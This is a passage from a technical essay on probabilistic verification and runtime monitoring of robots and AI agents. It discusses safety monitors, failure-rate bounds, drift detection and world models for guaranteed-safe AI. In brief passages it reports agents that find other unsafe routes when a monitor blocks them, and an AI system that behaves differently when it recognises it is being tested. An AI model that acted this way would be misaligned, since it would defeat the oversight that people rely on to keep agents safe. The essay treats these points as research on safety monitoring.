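| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, means little because the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario at that threshold. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more informative. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, and the other three less than a second ahead. The shortest was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds that one check takes.

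The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, in simulated homes.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

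Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe behaviour and completed tasks by the same proportion. Stopping them at a threshold of 0.5 reduced unsafe behaviour by nearly half and completed tasks by almost a third, so the chain distinguishes risky runs from safe ones better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Warning the agent worked much better, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65% and completed tasks by 20%. Some of this improvement may have come from reminding the agent of the rule. None of the published conditions gives the same reminder regardless of the predicted risk, so the experiment can't show how much the prediction contributed.

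*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites the 65% reduction and calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The review also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions. Although 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When blocked, the agents found other unsafe routes.

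Such detours also make estimation harder. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it while monitoring. An agent that a monitor repeatedly interrupts may enter states that unmonitored agents rarely reached, and the chain will be based on little data about those states. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

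### Do agents' runs fit a Markov chain?

An engineer can test whether logged runs behave like a Markov chain over the chosen states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a procedure that automatically groups similar steps into states, using features such as the type of tool and whether an error occurred. The procedure then estimates a chain that ends in success or failure and applies two tests.

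The first is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The second tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one when the present state is already known. It fits a second chain, whose probabilities depend on the last two states, and compares the two chains by the Akaike information criterion,

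AIC = 2 × (number of free probabilities) − 2 × (log-likelihood of the data).

The comparison favors the chain with the lower value, so the longer memory has to improve the fit enough to justify the extra probabilities. The procedure accepts the simple chain only if it passes both tests.

On 30 artificial data sets of 300 runs each, generated by a true Markov chain, the procedure accepted the chain every time. On 15 data sets from a process with a two-step memory, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test never rejected the simple chain, while the AIC comparison rejected it every time. An engineer who only checks that runs take about as long as predicted can therefore miss the memory.

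Another experiment generated 400 runs for each of seven imitation agents, fitted a chain to half of the runs and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. But a good fit was to be expected, because these runs too came from a Markov chain. According to the paper, the results do not prove that real agents' runs are Markov, and tests on SWE-bench, where agents repair software, and τ-bench, where they use tools in conversation with a user, must wait until suitable step-by-step data are available.

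Given enough data, the AIC comparison would probably detect the problem with the stove. The agent never returns in the first minute of an errand, but if it was also away in the previous minute, it returns with probability 90/450, or 0.2. It would be much harder to detect, by looking one step further back, that the agent is acting on an instruction it read twenty steps ago. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only successful runs, so for a safety property the engineer would need to repeat it with the time to a violation. The chain also passes the test too easily when the sample is small. With 30 runs, the test rejects the chain at the usual 5% level only if the gap between the curves exceeds about 0.24.

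The paper also describes a check that doesn't require defining states. Suppose an agent succeeds in 72% of attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed in all five of five attempts on 0.72⁵, or 19%, of tasks. If it instead always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 44% chance per attempt on the rest, its average is still 72%, but it succeeds in all five attempts on 51% of tasks. A large gap between the observed rate and the rate expected under independence means that attempts share a hidden cause, such as the difficulty of the task, so one chain with one success probability does not describe them all.

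### Two checks that miss the same document

Hidden causes also affect the monitors that guard an agent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. By then the monitor has a record of all earlier steps and doesn't need to predict the agent's choices. The remaining uncertainty is about the data and the tools, for example whether a file contains personal information and whether the redaction tool has removed it.

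To estimate a tool's failure rate, an engineer runs it on labelled data and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit. If a checker misses 50 of 1,000 documents that contain personal information, the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is 6.3%. The engineer then combines the failure rates of several tools, and the result depends on how their failures are related.

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of sensitive documents, and a document leaks only if both miss it. Out of 10,000 sensitive documents, each checker misses 500. If the failures are independent, the second checker misses 5% of the first one's 500, so 25 documents leak, or 0.25%. If both checkers fail on the same documents, perhaps scanned pages that neither can read, 500 leak, or 5%. Running one tool twice can produce this complete overlap. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that if a redaction tool misses something on the first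 pass, it will miss it on the second.

The engineer can measure the overlap by running both checkers on the same labelled documents and counting the documents that both miss. If both checkers miss none of the same documents in a sample of 1,000, the rule of three gives a joint failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Testing each checker on a separate set of documents does not measure the overlap.

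Dependence matters much less when a single failure is enough to cause harm. The probability that at least one of the two checkers misses a document is 9.75% if they are independent and at most 10% if they are not.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues illustrate both rules with an agent that redacts file A, joins it to file B and sends the result to another company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and redaction fails. Under independence, the second route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

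0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

In the worst case, redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, which raises the probability of the second route to 0.1. These failures never occur when file B is also sensitive, so there is no overlap to subtract and the total is 0.3. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the independent calculation.

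For longer runs, a program has to find the worst case. The exact method assigns a probability to every combination of the yes-or-no facts. This example has 64 combinations, and each new fact doubles the number. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the exact worst case. An engineer who knows that two facts are independent, or positively or negatively correlated, can tighten the bound by adding this as a constraint.

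The evaluation covered 197 runs of shell commands and 377 runs of agents calling tools, leaving out runs too complicated for the exact calculation. With a risk limit of 20%, the method blocked every shell run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and no others. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of the risky runs. The method took an average of 0.2 seconds per shell run and 0.3 seconds per tool-calling run.

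The proof already guarantees the perfect detection rate, so the experiment's new finding is that the method rarely blocked a run unnecessarily. The 60% figure exaggerates the harm from assuming independence, because the simulation also drew each failure rate at random from its range instead of using the upper limit. In a second test with upper limits, the simulation caught 96% of the risky shell runs at the 20% limit and 83% at a 50% limit. The researchers generated the failure rates at random in all these tests, so the results don't show how often a real agent leaks data.

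Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 36% under independence, but only 20% if they contain the same data. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues declared all input files positively correlated, 39% of the simulation's blocks at the 20% limit were unnecessary, compared with 2% for their own method. (The constraint printed in the paper only excludes negative correlation. Independence would satisfy it, so the test must have assumed a stronger connection.)

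The worst-case bound becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the bound is 50 × 0.02 = 1, whereas assuming independence gives 64%. The monitor would then block nearly every long task unless the engineer can supply information about how the files are correlated.

The method also assumes that attackers can't influence when tools fail. A checker that misses 5% of ordinary documents may miss every document an attacker has written to get past it. Someone also has to specify what each command does to sensitive data, which is difficult when an agent writes and runs its own scripts.

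### Computing the model's choices exactly

A language model's probabilities can sometimes be read from the model itself instead of estimated from logs, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses these probabilities as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain in which each state is the text written so far. A model checker can then compute, for instance, the probability that the text becomes biased, as measured by a program that counts certain words, within a given number of tokens.

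Following every token would produce far too many texts, so at each step the tool keeps only the most likely tokens, until it reaches a chosen total probability, such as 0.9, or a maximum number of tokens, such as three, whichever comes first. All other tokens lead to a single final state. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, the followed texts account for 35% of the total after ten tokens and 12% after twenty. Some of the remaining texts may also be biased, so the computed probability of bias is only a lower bound.

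The method covers text generation alone. When an agent calls a tool, the next part of its text comes from outside, and the language model has no exact probability for what a real server or user will send back. If π(*a* | *s*) is the known probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, the transition probability is

P(s, s′) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) · δ(s,*a*)(s′),

where the sum covers all actions and δ, the environment's response, has to come from somewhere else.

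Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, take δ as given. They start from a complete MDP of a small game, describe each state to a language model in words and ask for an action. Their program follows only the transitions that the chosen actions make possible, then passes the resulting chain to Storm, a model checker. The prompt contains only the current state, so there is no need to group conversations into coarse states, but the method doesn't cover agents that remember earlier steps. They also fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The results therefore describe one set of choices, and another seed might produce a different one.

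One of the games is a frozen lake of 16 squares, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability about 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. Four of the five small language models tested fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a controller trained by trial and error. The fifth satisfied the property of never falling in, but it could reach only four squares, too few to get to the goal.

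All these probabilities are exact only for ice on which one move in three goes as intended.

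## Checking the model against the world after deployment

Transition probabilities can be right when the engineer estimates them and wrong a few months later. Suppose a detector misses 1% of objects in clear air and 10% in fog. If 5% of the objects in the test data appear in fog, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

If the car then spends the winter in a region where 30% of objects appear in fog, the miss rate rises to 3.7%, even though the detector has not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the data and those in use.

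A model with separate error rates for clear air and fog needs only one new number, the share of fog, which a visibility sensor can supply quickly. If fog still occurred on only 5% of trips, the chance of three or more foggy trips out of 15 would be about 4%. To notice the higher miss rate directly, the engineer would need about 300 objects, and someone would have to check which of them the detector missed. Separate rates don't help if the 10% miss rate in fog becomes wrong, for example because the fog is denser than in the tests or the lens is scratched.

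People can also cause a shift. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes robots that ask a user for help when they can't narrow their options to one. The success rate is guaranteed only if users help correctly, because the calibration data contain only correct decisions. A user who picks the wrong option may lead the robots into situations unlike any in those data.

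Some changes repeat, so they can be predicted. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a route past a staff kitchen, where the robot gets stuck with probability 0.1 in the morning and 0.4 at lunchtime. Before each task, the paper's program gets the probabilities for that time of day from a separate forecasting model, then builds and solves a new MDP. For a delivery task in a building with 94 mapped locations and four doors, this took less than seven seconds.

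The probabilities then stay fixed until the task ends. In the basic version, the robot also assumes that a door it has found open stays open, although somebody may close it. Lacerda and colleagues suggest making the robot discard the result of each successful check as soon as it has used it. *Now or later?*, by Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues, points out that a robot's plan can only be as good as its predictions about the world. Forecasts by time of day can't predict a change that hasn't happened before, such as building work in the corridor.

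### Testing on data held back

Before release, the engineer can set aside part of the log, estimate the probabilities from the rest and check how well the model predicts the part set aside. Setting aside whole days works best, preferably the most recent ones. Selecting rows at random would put observations of the same crowded afternoon in both parts, so the model would seem to predict new data better than it does.

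The engineer should compare whole outcomes as well as single steps, but some outcomes can match even when the model is wrong. The delivery robot described earlier finds its doorway blocked with probability 0.1 on first arrival and 0.5 after a blockage. An engineer who overlooks this dependence on the previous attempt and counts all approaches together will find 15.2% of them blocked. The resulting chain still predicts exactly the right delivery failure rate, 2.5%, so checking that rate would not reveal the mistake.

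This agreement is to be expected. In any set of complete runs, the runs leave each intermediate state as many times as they enter it, counting a start there as an entry. A chain fitted to those runs therefore always reproduces the share that ended in each final state, even if the process has memory. Comparing these shares on held-back runs from the same source mainly tests whether there were enough data.

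The mistake shows up in other outcomes. The fitted chain predicts that 2.0% of deliveries meet at least two blockages, but the true figure is 4.3%, so in 1,000 held-back deliveries the engineer would see about 43 such cases instead of the predicted 20. Checking durations, repeated events and success within a deadline can reveal this kind of mistake, as can testing directly whether the previous state helps to predict the next one.

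The memory matters once the policy changes. Suppose the robot takes the detour after its first blockage instead of trying the doorway again, and the detour fails with probability 0.018. The fitted chain predicts a failure probability of 0.024, above the limit of 0.02, so the engineer would reject the policy even though its true failure probability, 0.016, meets the requirement.

Whole outcomes also show how small errors accumulate over a long route. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) describes a robot that plans routes through a series of waypoints. The map includes a link between two waypoints only if the robot completes it often enough in 20 trial runs. If all 20 succeed, the paper estimates the true success probability at 95.5%, which matches adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Over an average route of about 10 waypoints, the success probability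 is then 62.3%. If the map also accepted links with 18 successes out of 20, a route made of such links would have a success probability of 22.0%.

An engineer who estimated a probability of 1 from 20 successes out of 20 would have predicted that the route never fails. The paper reports that, with the stricter rule, routes were more likely to succeed than not. This is consistent with a success probability of 62.3%, but also with one of 90%.

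### Predicted and observed success

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) presents a planner that uses conformal prediction to reach a user-chosen success rate, and evaluates the planner in 61 environments.

| Promised success rate | Missions that succeeded | Same targets, competing planner |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| 85% | 95.1% | 75.0% |

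The planner exceeded all three targets, while the competing planner missed them all. But the 98.4% success rate reflects one failure in 61 environments, and its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 91% to nearly 100%, so the result can't establish that the true rate is at least 95%. The test environments also came from the distribution for which the guarantee holds, so the experiment doesn't test the method under distribution shift.

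Physical trials can reveal faults in the model that more simulation would not. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) studies a robot that hands objects to a person. The researchers compared the success rate computed by the model checker PRISM first with simulations, because physical experiments are expensive, and then with experiments on the real robot. They revised their models where necessary to bring the results into agreement. The revised model fits the trials partly because of these revisions, so an independent test of its accuracy would need new trials. The study covered only people who know the robot and want the handover to succeed, and the success rate might be different for people new to the robot.

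Long deployments could provide much better evidence. The robots that Lacerda and colleagues describe worked for up to four months at a time, at sites including offices and a care home for elderly people in Vienna. Each task began with a calculated probability of success. The published evaluation reports model sizes, solution times and a working delivery task, but doesn't compare those probabilities with how often the robots succeeded. The deployments therefore show that the method is practical on a real robot, but not whether its guarantees were accurate.

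Such a comparison would need little more than a record of each prediction and its outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot carries out 400 tasks with a predicted success probability of 0.9 and 100 lunchtime tasks with 0.6. The model predicts 360 + 60 = 420 successes, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the robot succeeds 398 times, the model probably overestimates the chance of success. If 358 of those successes come from the first group and 40 from the second, the predictions for the first group are good and the lunchtime ones are too high. The predictions should be recorded before the tasks begin, since a model updated afterwards has already used the outcomes.

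### Scoring each prediction

A monitor can also compare the model with the world at every step, without waiting for whole tasks to end. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use "alignment" to mean agreement between a model and its environment. At each step, their monitor takes the model's probabilities for the next state, waits for the next state and scores the prediction. One of their scores is the Brier score,

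Σ (*y*(*x′*) − 1 if *x′* occurred, or *y*(*x′*) − 0 if it did not)²,

where *y*(*x′*) is the predicted probability of state *x′* and the sum covers all states. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a completely wrong one. If the model gives the doorway a 10% chance of being blocked, a clear doorway scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and a blocked one scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average score is 0.18 if the model is right.

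The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues also use the spherical score, another proper rule, which is the negative of the observed state's predicted probability divided by the square root of the sum of the squared predictions.

The monitor estimates the average expected score, which can't be observed directly because it depends on the true probabilities. It uses the average of the observed scores as its estimate and puts a confidence sequence around it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the average expected score at every step. This guarantee holds even if the environment isn't a Markov chain or changes over time. Each update takes about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible next states.

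A score is hard to interpret by itself. If the true probabilities are *q*, the expected Brier score is

(1 − Σ *q*(*x′*)²) + Σ (*y*(*x′*) − *q*(*x′*))².

The first part measures how random the world is, and only the second measures the model's error. A correct model of a doorway that is blocked 10% of the time scores 0.18, and so does a model that predicts 30% for a doorway that is never blocked. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose a differential monitor, which tracks the difference between the model's score and a reference model's. The world's randomness cancels out, so the monitor shows which model has predicted better so far.

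They tested this monitor on eight Markov chains from a collection of PRISM benchmarks, using each original chain as the world and a corrupted copy as the model. They ran each test five times for up to 1,000 steps. When they corrupted the copy by replacing each nonzero probability with its reciprocal and rescaling, which makes rare transitions common, the monitor identified the original as better after 29 to 52 steps on average. When they instead added random noise of up to 0.05 to each probability, the monitor needed 71 to 105 steps on five chains and reached no decision on the other three.

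The five quick decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the noise also gave positive probabilities to transitions that never happen. In a chain with 100 states, these transitions would together receive more than half of the probability in each row, a very large error. The three undecided cases are a better guide to how the monitor handles a model that is nearly right.

### What the scores miss

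An error in the model can be large enough to break a requirement and still have little effect on the score. For example, the robot no longer meets its requirement if the probability of a blocked doorway doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the expected scores of the old model and a correct one differ by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per approach. The differential monitor would need about 5,000 approaches to detect the change with 95% confidence, according to the published formula. A single planned check of how often the doorway is blocked would usually detect it in about 100 approaches. The monitor needs more data because it allows unlimited checks and has to work for any pair of models.

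The monitor also averages over the entire past. Suppose the probability changes after 10,000 approaches. By then, the old model has built up a lead of 0.02 per approach over a reference model that predicts 0.2, and the reference model needs another 10,000 approaches to catch up. An engineer can restart the monitor regularly and divide the permitted error among the restarts, but each new monitor then has less data.

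Hidden memory may leave the score unchanged. The detector in the earlier example misses 10% of frames, and each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. A model that predicts a 10% miss rate in every frame has an expected score of 0.18, the same as if the misses were independent. A reference model that uses the previous frame's outcome would score about 0.07, so the differential monitor could expose the problem, but only if someone first suspects the memory and builds that reference model.

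A deployed monitor may also never have access to the true state. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the monitor observes every state completely and leave partial observation for later work. When a car's detector misses a pedestrian, only other evidence can reveal the error. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 15 metres on an empty road, the car's software can infer that the detector missed the pedestrian in several earlier frames, but if the pedestrian is never detected, the log shows an empty road.

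Even with complete observations, some errors matter more than others. In one example by Henzinger and colleagues, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, and the probability of staying safe is 0.9. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One stays inside the group and is harmless, but the other leads out of it and reduces the true probability of staying safe to 0. A monitor that gives more weight to transitions out of the group distinguished the wrong model from the right one earlier than the ordinary monitor did.

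The engineer has to choose these weights, and Henzinger and colleagues say they have no principled method for deriving them from a property. For known transitions, the sensitivities from the engineer's ranking would be a reasonable start. If the model rules out a transition, one correctly recorded occurrence of it proves the model wrong, so no statistical test is needed.

### Updating the probabilities

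The monitor detects that a model is wrong but does not repair it. In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) propose keeping the model up to date while the software runs. Their approach, KAMI, updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and rechecks the requirements on the updated model. An actual or predicted violation can trigger automatic reconfiguration or recovery. They demonstrated KAMI with numerical simulations of a Markov chain for a set of cooperating web services.

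Bayesian updating, which adds new counts to old ones, suits a probability that is unknown but constant. If the probability changes, the old counts slow the estimate's response. For example, if a doorway was blocked on 10% of the first 10,000 approaches and is then blocked 20% of the time, the estimate will take another 10,000 approaches to reach 15%.

A common remedy is to discount old data. After each approach, the new estimate is

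λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the doorway was blocked, 0 if not),

where λ is slightly less than 1. The value of λ determines both how much the estimate fluctuates and how quickly it follows a change. The doorway robot meets its requirement as long as *p*, the probability of a blocked doorway, is at most 0.125. Suppose *p* has been 0.1 for a long time and jumps to 0.2.

| λ | Standard error before the jump | Approaches until the average estimate passes 0.125 |
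|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 288 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 2,877 |
| no discount, 10,000 earlier approaches | 0.003 | 3,333 |

With λ = 0.99, the estimate reacts quickly but is above 0.125 roughly 12% of the time even when nothing has changed. With λ = 0.999, such false alarms are rare, but after a change the robot makes about 240 deliveries before the estimate passes the limit, and four or five more of them fail than the old model predicts. No value of λ makes the estimate both fast and precise. The trade-off is much worse for a rare failure, because the robot may not observe any failures before the old data have lost their weight.

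### Finding the time of a change

Discounting treats the world as if it changed a little all the time. If changes are sudden and infrequent, the engineer can do better by finding when the change happened and discarding only the data from before it.

One method compares two periods with a likelihood-ratio test. *CT-NOR* (2012) uses such a test to alert system administrators when the dependencies between events in a system have changed. For the doorway, suppose 100 of 1,000 approaches were blocked last month and 40 of 200 this week. The test compares how well the counts fit one shared probability (0.117) and two separate ones (0.1 and 0.2). Twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is 14.2, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. This threshold is for two periods chosen in advance. An engineer who tries every possible dividing line needs a higher one, because each try adds a chance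 of a false alarm, as does each repeated check of an ordinary confidence interval.

For continuous use, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method keeps a running total of evidence for a change whose size the engineer must choose in advance. To detect a jump from 0.1 to 0.2, each blocked approach adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to the total and each clear one subtracts 0.12. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of clear approaches doesn't delay the alarm, as it did for the average score. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 6.9, a false alarm occurs on average no more than once in 1,000 approaches, and a real jump takes roughly 150 approaches to detect. Raising the threshold to 9.2 lowers the false alarm limit to once in 10,000 approaches and adds only about 50 approaches to the detection delay.

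Bayesian methods for detecting changes need a prior assumption about how often changes occur. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) explains that detection is impossible without prior information about the time between changes, because the most likely explanation of any data is then a change at every step. Some delay in detection is unavoidable with any method because, as the paper also points out, a single strange observation can be an outlier or the start of a new period, and only later observations can distinguish the two.

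Finding when a change happened is also harder than detecting that it happened. *A new model for preferential attachment scheme with time-varying parameters* (2022) tests a search for one change in simulated records of a growing network. The search interval contained the change in all 500 trials when it covered 22% of the record, in 83% of trials after it was narrowed to 13%, and in only 67% after it was narrowed to 5%. After an alarm, an engineer should therefore keep only data that starts somewhat after the estimated time of the change. Losing some good data makes the new estimate less precise, but keeping data from before the change would bias it.

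### What to do while the model is in doubt

For some time after an alarm, the old probabilities are unreliable and there are too few new observations to replace them. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that an autonomous vehicle must detect when visibility, sensor confidence or road conditions leave the range for which engineers validated it, and determine what this means for safe operation. Designers can decide much of this before release by calculating which actions still meet the requirement when a probability is unknown.

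The doorway robot has such an action, the detour. If the robot no longer knows how often the doorway is blocked, the doorway route is certain to fail eventually in the worst case, so a robust policy takes the detour, which has a failure probability of 0.018. The detour is safe only if the cause of the alarm has not affected it too, as a crowded conference might. If no available action meets the requirement in the worst case, the robot has to stop or hand the task to a person.

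Taking the detour every time creates a new problem, because the robot then collects no data on the doorway and will never find out that the crowd has left. It could continue to send one delivery in 20 through the doorway. If the doorway is blocked 20% of the time, deliveries through it fail with probability 0.0345, so the overall failure probability is

0.95 × 0.018 + 0.05 × 0.0345 = 0.0188,

which is still within the limit of 0.02. The limit holds as long as the doorway is blocked less than about 30% of the time.

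The robot makes only 50 of these trials in 1,000 deliveries, and if it finds the doorway blocked in 10 of the 50, the 95% interval for *p* is still 0.10 to 0.34. A camera at the doorway would provide the same information much sooner and without risking any deliveries, as long as the engineer counts separate blockages and not successive pictures of the same person.

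## Judging a guarantee that rests on an environment model

A reviewer often sees only the final result of a verification, a probability with the word "verified" attached, and has to decide how far to trust it. Repeating the calculation would catch only an error in the model checker. The reviewer can learn more by asking about the model:

1. Where did each influential number come from?
2. How many observations stand behind it?
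3. Under what conditions did someone gather them?
4. What does the model leave out?
5. How far does the result move across the plausible range of the inputs?
6. What observation would show that the model is wrong?

### A claim about a warehouse trolley

Suppose the maker of a self-driving trolley states: "We have formally verified that the trolley completes a shift without hitting anyone with probability 0.999." (The claim and its figures are invented.) The reviewer asks for the model and finds that the trolley crosses a walkway 100 times per shift. On each crossing, a person steps out in front of it with probability 0.002, and the detector misses that person with probability 0.005. Every miss causes a collision, so the collision probability per shift is about

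100 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.001.

Doubling either input doubles the result, so the reviewer needs to know where both came from. The warehouse manager estimated from memory how often people step out. The miss rate comes from trials in which employees stepped out on purpose 1,000 times and the detector missed 5 of them.

The manager's figure is not based on recorded observations. When the reviewer asks for a range, the manager says that people step out on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 crossings. The detector's 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.0016 to 0.0116. That interval assumes 1,000 independent trials, but only five employees took part, with 200 trials each.

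The conditions of the trials matter more here than their number. All five misses involved the one employee who wore a dark uniform. In a warehouse where everyone wears that uniform, the miss rate would be closer to 5/200, or 2.5%, and the collision probability would be five times the claimed figure.

The model also assumes that the brakes always work and that people step out one at a time. The reviewer can roughly estimate the effect of such an omission. If the brakes fail in 1 of 1,000 emergency stops and the trolley makes about 0.2 such stops per shift, brake failures add about 0.0002 to the collision probability, a fifth of the claimed total.

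The collision probability is 0.00016 with both inputs at the favourable ends of their ranges and about 0.0115 with both at the unfavourable ends. The probability of a shift without a collision is therefore between 0.988 and 0.9998, even before the reviewer allows for uniforms or brakes.

One way to test the model is to count, with a camera, how often people step out. The model predicts about 10 times in 50 shifts, and if the manager's figure were right, the chance of counting 20 or more would be only about 0.3%. Waiting for a collision is a poor test, because even at the unfavourable end of the range there is a 56% chance that 50 shifts would pass without one.

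The maker could rewrite the claim like this:

> If people step out on 1 crossing in 500 and the detector misses 1 in 200 of them, the trolley has a 0.999 probability of completing a shift of 100 crossings without hitting anyone. The rate of stepping out is the manager's estimate, which nobody has checked against a count. The miss rate comes from 1,000 staged trials with five employees, and all five misses involved the only dark uniform. Across the plausible range of both rates, the probability lies between 0.988 and 0.9998, assuming the same mix of clothing as in the trials. We also assume that the brakes always work and that people step out one at a time. We will withdraw the claim if camera footage shows 20 or more people stepping out in 50 shifts.

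This version is less impressive, but a warehouse with dark uniforms can see that the figure does not apply to it.

### World models for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a guarantee of this general kind. The guarantee would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, so it is an environment model on a much larger scale. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

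They argue that tests alone are not enough because the results hold only while the system's use resembles the tests. For example, a million miles of safe driving is weaker evidence if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. A deceptive AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

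| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested by whether they give enough credence to models that people have written |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
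| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 resembles verification against an unrestricted environment. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can do this for an economy or an ecosystem. For those systems, a language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices so that each run simulates one possible course of events. People can read and audit the program, but it may not predict well.

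Another option is to learn the model from data with Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each candidate theory given the data. Many other learning methods produce a single explanation and can make wrong predictions with high confidence in a new situation. Exact Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks or random sampling. The most ambitious option is to derive the model from physics, which would take an immense amount of computation.

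People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying only a set of permitted behaviours and having the verifier check all of them.

They also allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proven safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

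(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the same expression as in the improved simulation lemma. To reach 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε must be no more than about 0.00001. Someone still has to justify that value, and it is hard to see what data could justify it for a model that includes human society.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects to this scheme in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Whoever presents the proof must still convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough. At that point, Hatfield-Dodds would rather do threat modelling directly, by listing the possible dangers and asking why each would or would not be a problem. He supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks some papers claim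 too much for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They answer that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. They accept that the model's accuracy remains to be shown, but argue that stating the beliefs is an improvement. The trolley example partly supports them. A list of threats would have included a person stepping out, but the model also showed how strongly the result depended on the manager's guess. However, writing assumptions into a model helps only if the people who rely on the result get to see them, and the original claim, which was based on the same model, mentioned none of them.

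Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is to pose a serious danger. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to predict. But the AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it as it goes, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be spread across a neural network that nobody can audit.

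### Can a model be accurate enough?

Critics have also argued that neither the models nor the data will reach the necessary accuracy in the near future. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed.

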